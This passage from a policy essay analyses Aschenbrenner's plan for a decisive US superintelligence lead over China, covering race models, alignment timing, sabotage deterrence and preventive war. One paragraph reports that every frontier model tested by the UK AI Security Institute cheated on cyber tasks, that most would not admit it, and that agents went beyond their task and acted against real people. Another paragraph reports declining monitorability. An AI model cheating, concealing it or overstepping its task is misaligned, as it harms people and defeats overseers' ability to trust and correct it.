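If distillation is the main reason the gap is small, the United States can widen it by policing accounts and keeping its best models private. There were signs of this by late November, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could push Chinese models as much as nine months behind. If Chinese researchers are making most of the progress themselves, the gap will be much harder to widen. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens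 of strong Chinese developers against three American leaders, so holding back one or two wouldn't stop the rest.

Even on the hopeful view, the United States is far from a two-year lead. The gap CAISI measured in the spring would have to roughly triple by about 2028, on Aschenbrenner's dates.

### Has Washington followed the plan?

The government came closest to adopting Aschenbrenner's language in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and it wanted the Pentagon to make AI supplies a top national defence priority. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2024), in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, noted that the commission offered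 hardly any evidence that China was racing for AGI. The commission's recommendations aren't binding, and Congress hasn't created the programme.

A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order, again with comparisons to the Manhattan Project. It uses the Department of Energy's national laboratories to speed up science with AI. It doesn't merge the AI companies or aim to build superintelligence, so it shares little with the Project except the rhetoric. Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre plan involving OpenAI, is a private investment.

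*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checked the rest of his political forecasts in May 2026:

| What Aschenbrenner expected | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Leading companies merge into a joint venture | They still competed |
| Congress appropriates trillions of dollars | It had not |
| Democracies form a coalition to build AGI | Washington made separate deals, country by country |
| The government tightens export controls | It loosened them |

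The nearest thing to a coalition is Pax Silica, a group that the State Department formed in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Its members include Japan, South Korea and Britain, but also the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy. They have not agreed to build AI together. Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, had championed the Manhattan Project proposal as a member of the commission.

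This doesn't prove Aschenbrenner wrong, since on his timetable the Project doesn't begin until 2027/28. He also predicted that officials would change their minds suddenly once they saw what AI could do. The administration dismissed most talk of AI safety before Mythos, and its turn afterward looks much like what he predicted. So far, though, it has responded by controlling who can use the models, and has left the companies to build them.

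Many participants at the Capitol meeting doubted that a Manhattan Project for AI was feasible. The original was secret, centralised and dominated by the government from the start, while AI research is largely private, international and open. Taking over existing companies would be different and probably harder. Without such a project, the United States' lead could belong to three rival companies, none of which could offer China a deal.

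### Who would decide that the race is over?

Even if the United States gets far enough ahead, Aschenbrenner's offer works only if Beijing agrees that it has lost, and the past year suggests how hard that would be. In the summer of 2026, anyone could download and test GLM-5.2 and K3, yet informed estimates of the American lead still ranged from a few weeks to most of a year. The final stage of the race would involve secret models, and neither government could test the other's.

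The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explains why talking doesn't easily settle such disagreements. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and each has a reason to exaggerate, so neither can simply believe the other. Proving a capability can also make it less effective. If the United States showed China how it could find Chinese submarines, China would change how it hid them. The United States could safely publish solutions to famous scientific problems, but that would show that its AI was brilliant, not that it could disarm anyone.

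Beijing would have reasons to doubt even good evidence of an American lead. Chinese models have been behind since 2023 but have repeatedly narrowed the gap. Schneider puts it at 18 months when ChatGPT appeared, then nine, then 12, then perhaps six. Beijing could easily assume that a sudden American lead was also temporary, or hope to erase it by theft or sabotage. It might be right to do so until quite late, because in an intelligence explosion a lead that still looked like six months could become decisive within a year.

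Domestic politics would make an American announcement of victory less convincing. Companies that want subsidies or lighter regulation and officials asking Congress for money have good reason to say that China is right behind the United States. Chinese leaders are hearing much the same at home. An October article in the state-owned China Daily, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the difference between the two countries' best models at around 3%, the lowest on record. If President Xi's advisers believe a figure like that, they will probably think the announcement is a bluff.

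## Does a lead buy time for safety, or does the race use it up?

Aschenbrenner wants the lead for safety as well as for bargaining. Nobody has solved *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals people intend. He expects it to be hardest in the middle of the intelligence explosion, when the systems become much smarter than the people checking them. He argues in Situational Awareness that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it then to work on the problem, while a country with a rival close behind would have to keep going.

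### What a six-month pause costs

A six-month pause reduces a two-year lead to 18 months but turns a two-month lead into a four-month deficit. Suppose, for example, that an intelligence explosion takes a year in either country, the American one begins in month 0, and only the United States pauses.

| American lead at the start | China's explosion begins | United States finishes | China finishes |
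|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | Month 24 | Month 18 | Month 36 |
| 8 months | Month 8 | Month 18 | Month 20 |
| 2 months | Month 2 | Month 18 | Month 14 |

With a two-year lead, the United States would have superintelligence six months before China's intelligence explosion began. With an eight-month lead, roughly what CAISI measured in spring 2026, it would still finish first, but narrowly.

Each month also matters more during the intelligence explosion. At the speed Aschenbrenner expects, a two-month lead means the leader's algorithms are about seven times as efficient as the rival's. If the leader then paused for six months, the rival's algorithms would end up about 46 times as efficient as the leader's.

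If AI speeds up alignment research as much as other AI research, gaining six months could allow five years of safety work. But the AI systems doing that work would be the same ones that people weren't sure they could trust.

The leader could also slow down without stopping, by moving computing power to safety research. If progress depended only on computing power, moving half of it would shorten the lead by one month for every two months that pass. The American side might lose less than that. Schneider estimates that the rest of the world has at least ten times China's AI computing power, so a coalition could move half and still have at least five times as much as China. This probably uses up less of the lead than other ways of making time for safety, though competing companies now own most of those chips and need many of them to serve customers.

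All of this assumes that China can't steal the systems. In *The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner imagines officials considering a three-month delay because their safety measurements look ambiguous. They then learn that China has stolen the weights and begun its own intelligence explosion, so they no longer have a lead to use for the delay.

### Would the leader slow down?

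In September 2026, the day after Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down, President Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a moratorium, because he thought China would overtake the United States (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*).

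*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that Aschenbrenner assumes Washington would care enough about safety to use its lead for it. The events of September count against that assumption, but they aren't a full test. The American lead was only months long, and Aschenbrenner expects a country with a short lead to race. Trump also said that the dangers people were warning about wouldn't happen, whereas Aschenbrenner expects officials to be frightened by the time the decision matters.

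An experiment gives his view some support. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised the risk of a setback for a player who won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who were behind took more risks, and players who were ahead tended to take fewer.

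The evidence is weak, however. The researchers' preregistered predictions about the level of risk and people's attitudes to it failed. They found the effect of being ahead only in later exploratory analysis, and it was statistically significant in one version of that analysis but not in another. Being ahead also didn't have the same calming effect on players who had just made an unsafe choice. Whether the opponent had just taken a risk predicted players' choices better than being ahead did. The winners had, on average, made more unsafe choices than the losers, so the players who were ahead were often the ones least inclined to be careful.

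The effect of a lead on safety therefore depends on how a country gets it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, assume that racing means giving up some safety for speed. A company does this when it shortens its testing to release a model sooner. However, better protection against spies and tighter controls on chip exports can lengthen the American lead without making American systems less safe. Aschenbrenner wants both measures, but he also wants to build as fast as possible.

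### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of the tradeoff between speed and safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

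Suppose everyone knows that the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team has no reason to undercut the leader as long as the leader's safety level is no higher than

*s* = Δ / *e*

If Δ is greater than *e*, the leader can take every precaution.

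This formula supports Aschenbrenner, because a longer lead allows more safety. Suppose enmity is 1 and a rival could save six months by dropping every precaution. A two-month lead then allows a safety level of one-third, which leaves a two-in-three chance of disaster. A lead of six months or more allows total safety.

But halving enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. If China believed during the race that it would be safe after losing, it would have less reason to cut corners, and the United States could be more careful. In this model, Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference would do more for safety if it were credible before the race was over.

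Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about the teams' abilities can increase the danger. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
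| Four teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 50% | 60% | 61% |

When teams know only their own abilities, the weaker ones take the most risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weaker still. When teams also know each other's abilities, even a very able leader takes risks if a rival is close behind. In the third row, where ability matters less relative to cutting corners, shared knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

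Aschenbrenner's offer requires both governments to know who is ahead. That knowledge would be harmless if the American lead were large, because the leader could still take every precaution, but proving a small lead to Beijing could make both sides less careful. The fourth row supports his plan to merge the American companies, since a race among three American companies and one Chinese rival is more dangerous than a race between a single American project and China. However, this comparison is based on the assumption that the American companies are as hostile to one another as they are to China.

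The race model leaves out a great deal, since each team chooses its level of safety once and can't pause, steal or negotiate. Real governments also can't choose to know nothing, because they have spies and anyone can test a public AI model. The race model is useful mainly for showing that the length of the lead is only one of several things that determine how safe the winner can be.

### How much time would control require?

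Tegmark, the physicist who called Amodei's similar plan a delusion, expects people to build AGI before they know how to control it. In *The Hopium Wars* he calls the contest a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He argues that most alignment work teaches AI systems not to say harmful things, which is much easier than giving them harmless goals, and that the leading companies spend far less on control than on capability. He wants governments to approve AGI only after its developers prove quantitatively that it is safe, much as regulators require a jet engine to fail less than once in a million hours.

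Whether he is right depends on how far control research lags behind. A two-year lead would easily cover an extra six months of research, but no proposed lead would cover 20 years. Tegmark doesn't estimate the lag, but he says AGI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for. Aschenbrenner offers six months only as an example, with no calculation to support it.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the conditions for winning decisively are also the worst conditions for controlling the AI. If AI improved gradually, other countries could build their own systems or interfere before anyone had a decisive advantage. The winner's AI must therefore improve extremely fast to overtake the rivals' AI as well as their armies. At that speed, control methods that worked on one generation of AI may fail on a far more capable one, and researchers would have very little time to invent replacements.

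This objection is strongest when the lead is short. A country two years ahead could go through the intelligence explosion more slowly, as Aschenbrenner wants, and still finish well before its rival. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country might pull ahead gradually, but think its rivals would see this coming and act against it. They also argue that China would hold off attacking only if it thought it could still win, in which case the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

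Evidence from 2026 supports Tegmark's claim that control is behind. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five leading AI models tested by Britain's AI Security Institute had cheated on cyber security tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. In August the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its tests had gone beyond their task and taken action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls and resumed most of its testing around the end of September (AI Security Institute, 2026, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*). The institute could pause because it wasn't competing with anyone.

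In December the institute reported on *monitorability*, or how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and catch it when it misbehaves. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. It also states that alignment is not solved.

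These findings are about present systems, and better methods may reverse the trend. Aschenbrenner can also cite the findings as a reason to want more time. But if monitoring gets harder as AI gets more capable, safety will require a longer pause, and a country will need a larger lead to pause that long and stay ahead.

### One careful leader or several hurried ones

Aschenbrenner replies that giving up the United States' lead wouldn't remove the danger. Several countries and companies would then run the same risk at once, each with less time to be careful. Suppose a careful leader has a 10% chance of losing control, and a hurried racer has a 20% chance. If three hurried racers each built superintelligence and their failures were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 49%. The chance would be lower if they tended to fail together because they used similar methods,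 or if the first to succeed could stop the others.

This is a strong reply to anyone who wants the United States to slow down alone, but a weaker one to Tegmark or Katzke and Futerman, who want both countries to hold back. They compare the 10% with the risk that remains under an agreement, so the reply works against them only if Aschenbrenner is right that an early agreement would collapse.

### Who would control the winning system?

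Even if the United States could control superintelligence perfectly, the few Americans in charge of it could use it to seize power. Katzke and Futerman think a successful coup would become far more likely, so the United States could lose its democracy even if it beat China. A race makes this worse because the builders would work quickly and secretly, with little chance for the public or Congress to object.

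Aschenbrenner takes the danger of a coup seriously, but he thinks it comes mainly from companies. He thinks a chief executive with a private superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the government, and he wants the Project partly to provide "a sane chain of command". The American military could already seize control of the country by force. To guard against the government misusing its power, he relies on the courts, the constitution and generals refusing illegal orders. He also points out that nobody tries to restrain the government's nuclear weapons by giving companies their own.

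This is a persuasive argument for public over private control. But the restraints he relies on work largely because a government needs many people to carry out its orders, and some may refuse. Robot soldiers and police wouldn't refuse, which is why he fears a dictator who has them. He also notes that a chief executive wouldn't need the cooperation of employees whom AI had already replaced, and an American president with the same technology wouldn't need generals to cooperate either.

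Katzke and Futerman suggest that the AI itself would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, as people might want soldiers to do. That kind of alignment is harder, since the system must recognise and refuse illegal orders while still obeying legal ones.

Institutions could also help. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that Congress create a board of technical experts with the legal power to block the training of new models. Staff could report dangers through a protected channel and trigger an emergency pause. The project would also prepare plans for an attempt by insiders to seize power. These measures go well beyond Aschenbrenner's suggestion that the Senate confirm key officials. They would also make the United States more likely to use its lead for safety, because the project would have to stop at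 risk thresholds set before anyone knew how close China was. A president who feared losing could still press Congress to change the rules, or ignore the board and leave the courts to respond during an intelligence explosion that might last less than a year.

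## Would China wait for the offer, or act to stop the project?

Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first, at least when superintelligence first arrives. His offer to China is partly meant to prevent a last-ditch attack by the losing side. The obvious target of such an attack would be the leader's computing centres.

The offer may come too late to prevent an attack. China would have a reason to attack as soon as it expected to lose, and an attack could still work until the United States had built its new defences. Yet Aschenbrenner would not make the offer until an American victory was clear. If the computing centres were still vulnerable then, China could attack them instead of accepting the deal, although he assumes it would have no alternative. If they were no longer vulnerable, the most dangerous period would have passed without an offer. Washington could announce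 the terms years in advance, but his plan doesn't require it to.

### Can the United States race without risking war?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States can race for superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its nuclear-armed rivals haven't realised what superintelligence could do, if Washington deceives them about how close it is, or if China thinks its own chances of winning are good enough that it doesn't need to risk an attack. They believe each of these would undercut the case for racing.

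They say that if China doesn't know what superintelligence could do, it isn't racing, so the United States has nobody to beat. This is the weakest part of their argument, because Washington might want to get ahead if it expected China to start later, which is close to what Aschenbrenner thought in 2024. China's ignorance would then protect the project only until Beijing understood what superintelligence could do.

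Katzke and Futerman doubt that the United States could deceive China, for the same reasons they think a secret project would be hard to hide from inspectors. Even if China knew about the project, it might misjudge how close the project was to success. But the secrecy would have to end before the offer, because the deal depends on China believing it has lost.

China can reasonably expect to win only if the race is close, and in a close race the United States has no time to spare for safety. This is roughly the situation in 2026. If a two-year American lead ended China's hope of winning, China would have one less reason not to attack. Aschenbrenner thinks a healthy lead would calm the race, so this part of the argument weakens his case the most.

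The list leaves out deterrence. China might understand what was happening, expect to lose, and still not attack because it feared American retaliation. Katzke and Futerman reply that China might expect to keep the war limited, since Washington would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange. That is possible, but their conclusion then depends on a guess about how Chinese leaders would weigh the risk of losing against the risk of retaliation.

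They also describe a dilemma about spying. If Chinese agents can steal the project's research and weights, the American lead disappears. If security is good enough to stop them, China loses its easiest way of catching up and has more reason to use force. Tight security would also require the United States to concentrate its work in a few places, where a single attack could do more harm. The first two steps of Aschenbrenner's plan, securing the companies and merging them, could therefore make an attack more tempting and more effective.

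The dilemma has a middle case, in which China's spies might learn how the project was going without being able to copy it. A government that knew superintelligence was still years away would have less reason to panic. But good security would make it harder for China to learn this.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known theory of how rivals would respond comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research charity; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that any state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage it. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares strike first.

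Hendrycks and colleagues reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They picture a compound in the American desert that satellites could easily see, staffed by top researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. They argue that China would not wait for American dictates. It would have two reasons to act, because the United States might succeed and dominate it, or might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference addresses only the first reason. A Chinese government that fully trusted the promise might still want to stop a project it thought was reckless.

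They describe a ladder of responses that starts with spying and moves up through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and that the United States couldn't easily protect itself. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get at it. They consider it implausible that security could keep out a superpower, and think the attempt would drive away much of the talent that American companies rely on.

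In their view, this vulnerability should discourage governments from trying to dominate. To make the standoff less dangerous, they propose that rivals tell each other which activities would provoke sabotage, build data centres far from cities, let the other side check what they are doing, and agree not to fortify their sites. They compare the last proposal to the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. They see the standoff as a way to gain some years in which states could work out how to verify an agreement.

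Critics at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, think the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. A country ends up without its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it, so a determined government may as well try. If sabotage works 90% of the time and success is worth 20 times what the project costs, the government still gets back twice what it spends on average. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that attacks and suffers retaliation is far worse off than one that never attacked.

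Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that the threat is useful even against such a government. It would have to spend heavily on protecting its sites, which would slow it down, and refusing inspections would reveal its intentions. Its rivals could then respond more forcefully. They also reject the critics' complaint that threatening sabotage is coercive, arguing that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence.

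Part of this dispute is about whether MAIM is good policy, which matters less for Aschenbrenner than whether China would act as its supporters predict. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the two questions and breaks the prediction into three steps. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If it does expect that, he puts a 60% chance on its attacks delaying American AI by at least six months. If they do, he puts a 60% chance on the United States backing down rather than risking a world war. His numbers imply these outcomes:

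| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects to, but doesn't attack or doesn't cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |
| China causes the delay and the United States doesn't back down | 17% |

The third row is the outcome that MAIM's supporters predict, and Delaney thinks it fairly unlikely. But the last two rows add up to a 42% chance that China seriously disrupts the American effort. The last row includes the worst cases, in which both governments keep escalating. These figures rest on one researcher's judgments and are sensitive to them. If each of the three estimates were ten points higher, the third row would rise to 39%, and if each were ten points lower, it would fall to 15%. The steps also affect one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans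 to fight back.

### Would China see the threshold coming?

China watches American AI closely, and Delaney doubts that the companies' security could stop it from doing so. But it is easier to find out what a company has built than to predict what that will lead to. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem less convinced than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China may not recognise the danger until it is too late to act.

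Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would be justified once a rival has a huge number of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, objects that superintelligence could follow within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts allow months or years, and Aschenbrenner's own estimate is about a year. Beijing would probably have enough time to respond in a year if it knew when that year had started.

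China might not know when to act, because AI is gradually taking over the leading companies' research and no single day marks the change. Delaney points out that the United States could keep expanding in small steps, none of which looked worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague threat can still deter. For instance, the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack. But everyone would notice a blackout, while only a few insiders might know how much of a company's research was automated.

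This uncertainty could make China hesitate, or make it attack too early. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, fears an early attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he recalls warning with two colleagues that under MAIM each side would watch the other with an intensity close to paranoia, which could result in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information raises the risk of war, but say this is true of any race for superintelligence.

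Mazarr nevertheless thinks an attack is unlikely, because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. AI might become superhuman at programming long before it was much use at running a war, and discoveries would still take years to test and manufacture. China would therefore not face total defeat at any single moment. He says most reports agree that Chinese experts see no such moment approaching and expect a long competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model.

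If Mazarr is right, the risk of a preventive attack is much lower than Katzke and Futerman suggest. But the gradual transition he describes is also unlikely to give the United States the overwhelming lead that Aschenbrenner's plan needs to persuade China to negotiate. The plan works best if superintelligence arrives suddenly and is decisive, which is also when China would have the strongest reason to attack.

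The political scientist Sarah Kreps is more favourable to speed in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection she wrote with Miles Brundage and colleagues. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which neither side knows what the other can do, and that a faster race could be safer if it were also more open. Aschenbrenner wants the speed without the openness. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, in effect replies that speed is the problem, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security.

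### How long would sabotage delay the project?

Delaney counts an attack as successful if it delays American AI by six months. That delay would be as long as the safety pause Aschenbrenner has in mind, and would cut an eight-month lead to two months. A single attack would therefore help China most when the race was close, though China would be most desperate when it was far behind. Erasing a two-year lead would take four successful attacks, against defences that improved after each attempt.

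The two sides disagree about how easy it would be to cause even one long delay. Mazarr says that neither country could strike hundreds of AI targets on the other's soil without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced AI depends on enormous data centres that are hard to put underground, companies with lax security, and a chip supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years. Both descriptions are partly true. An attacker would struggle to cripple the whole American industry, because it is large and has a lot of duplication, but might seriously damage the few sites that train the best models.

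The Project could make an attack easier. When three rival companies have separate data centres and separate research, an attack on one leaves the other two working. Merging them would remove much of that protection. The Project could spread its computers over many sites, but each extra site would need guarding.

China might also accept retaliation against its own AI. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, compares this to chess, in which a losing player may gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen. The United States and its allies have far more AI chips than China, so if each side wrecked some of the other's data centres, the Americans would have more to lose. A threat to respond in kind would probably not be enough to deter Beijing.

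Even so, sabotage tends to delay a determined government rather than stop it. Iran replaced the centrifuges it lost to Stuxnet and went on to enrich more uranium. A delay could still help China if it used the time to catch up or negotiate. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown, which would make it easier for Washington to back down.

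### Would China risk nuclear retaliation?

Mueller separates two questions that writers on AI often treat as one: whether AI would give a government a motive to attack, and whether the government would decide that attacking was a good idea. He points out that most of the discussion has been about the first.

A simple calculation shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose Beijing considers losing its independence and fighting a nuclear war equally bad. If *d* is the chance that American superintelligence would cost China its independence, *s* the chance that an attack would permanently prevent this, and *r* the chance that the attack would start a nuclear war, then attacking makes sense roughly when

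*s* × *d* > *r*

If Beijing puts *d* at 50%, it has a very strong motive to act. A missile strike on American data centres might have a 60% chance of working and a 40% chance of starting a nuclear war. It would remove 30 percentage points of risk and add 40, so China would do better to hold back. Covert sabotage might have only a 10% chance of working and a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war, so it would remove five points of risk and add one. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same government might reject an open attack and try covert sabotage that would probably fail. If China believed an American promise to leave it alone, *d* might fall so low that neither would be worth the risk.

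Mueller reaches a similar conclusion without numbers. He expects large attacks to be the easiest to deter, because their consequences are obvious and nobody could launch missiles at the United States anonymously. Some attacks must be too small to draw a nuclear response, though neither side can be sure where that threshold is. Below it, deterrence is weaker, especially if the attacker thinks nobody will be able to prove who did it. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to deny may also do less damage, so China's safest options are likely to be its least effective.

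China might misjudge where the limit is. Data centres that train AI may also serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces, so an attack that Beijing meant to be limited could look to Washington like the start of a war. Delaney also mentions the risk that the United States might ignore a serious warning, because China has issued many "final warnings" over the years without doing much afterwards.

The value of *d* depends on what Chinese leaders believe. James Fearon, who studies the causes of war, doubts that AGI could end mutual nuclear vulnerability. He argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that a disarming strike would be too complex to trust without realistic tests, and that the defender could respond with decoys and other ways of delivering its weapons. If he is right, the United States couldn't conquer China even with a far stronger economy and army. A Chinese government that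 agreed with him would see little reason to start a war over AI.

But even if Fearon is right, a frightened government may attack to prevent something that could never have happened. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power. Aschenbrenner does the opposite when he writes that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear rival. His plan even depends on making that case, because China will accept the deal only if it believes the United States will win decisively. A more convincing American case also gives China more reason to act while it can.

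### Why have states usually held back?

Governments have often considered preventive attacks on a rival's weapons programme and decided against them. The United States dropped its plans to strike China's nuclear sites before China's first test in 1964. In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the border, Soviet officials asked how Washington would react if Moscow attacked those sites. Moscow did not attack them, even though China's arsenal was still very small. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing a North Korean reactor but chose to negotiate, partly because a war could have killed huge numbers of people in South Korea.

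Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, which shows that preventive attacks do happen. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and neither did Iraq when Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. These cases suggest that countries attack when the target can't hit back very hard. The Project would belong to the United States, which has thousands of nuclear weapons and is better able to hit back than any other country.

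The most worrying precedent is Japan's attack on the United States in 1941, which Mueller cites as a disastrous war begun out of strategic desperation. Japan's leaders knew the United States was much stronger, but an American oil embargo was weakening Japan and they thought waiting would be worse than attacking. Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in AI would feel the same way. Nuclear weapons make the comparison less close, since Japan's leaders didn't have to expect their cities to be destroyed within hours.

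Unlike Japan, China could also let the Americans build AGI first, copy their work, and rely on its factories to put the technology to better use. Mueller calls this a "fast follower" strategy and notes that it would make espionage valuable and sabotage counterproductive. He adds that Beijing might doubt Washington's ability to control AGI that a private company had built. The Project would remove that doubt, and better security would make the strategy harder to carry out. Delaney also thinks China may count on catching up quickly, though its shortage of chips could hold it back even if it had the same models.

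An attack might also come during a war over something else. Aschenbrenner worried in 2024 that AGI would arrive at about the time China would be ready to invade Taiwan. If China and the United States were already fighting, Chinese leaders would have much less reason to spare American data centres, a point Delaney also makes. A large open attack may be most likely to happen this way, and it would not require Beijing to believe in superintelligence.

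### What happens when people play it out

Katzke and Futerman cite evidence from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies while AI becomes more powerful. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on the experience of the people who ran 43 games over four years. They report that players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. They suggest that a losing state without a treaty already protecting its autonomy could see the winner's AI as a threat to its existence, and so would feel justified in attacking.

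The game is interesting because the players discovered the danger for themselves, but it is weak evidence of how likely an attack is. The account rests on the organisers' observations, not a controlled experiment. The game is also premised on AI transforming the world, which real Chinese leaders may or may not believe. Most importantly, a player who starts a nuclear war only loses a game, so players probably take risks that they would never take with their own country.

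The games are more useful for showing what might provoke an attack than for estimating how often one would happen. They support Katzke and Futerman on the cause, since the losing side attacked because it feared what would happen after the race. They also suggest that the timing of reassurance matters, and Aschenbrenner would offer it late.

### Which side is more likely to attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines the problem from a political rather than a technical point of view. It works through three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. RAND's published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps this conclusion.

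According to extracts in the newsletter Import AI, the RAND study's analysis rests on four factors: how the balance of power is likely to shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country to get AGI to keep its advantage. Aschenbrenner forecasts all of these. His offer to China mainly affects the fourth factor, by giving Beijing a reason to think that conflict isn't inevitable.

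The United States could also address the second factor by making an attack less likely to succeed. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new military uses of AI, whoever is ahead. Mazarr combines similar measures with a formal promise by both countries not to attack each other's AI programmes. Back-up sites and better ways of tracing cyberattacks are attractive because they don't threaten China much. But Hendrycks and colleagues would object to heavy fortification, since China might take it as a sign that the United States was about to bid for dominance.

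The United States and China may also have more room to cooperate than the threat of sabotage implies. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a series of games. When he includes dangers that grow for everyone, such as misuse and AI that escapes control, he finds that they could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. This fits the point that China would have two reasons to fear an American project, one of which Washington should share.

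Burdette and Demelash also think a country is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A country with a monopoly might have new weapons and less fear of retaliation, and it would know that its advantage could disappear once others caught up. In Aschenbrenner's sequence, the United States would have the monopoly, and he has already told Patel that it should be working on a way to sabotage the Chinese project.

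## Could China trust a promise from a country that had already won?

Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States promise to leave China alone, and keep that promise after China can no longer punish a breach. Even if American leaders were sincere when they made the promise, China would have to guess what they or their successors would do with overwhelming power ten years later.

### Why sincerity isn't enough

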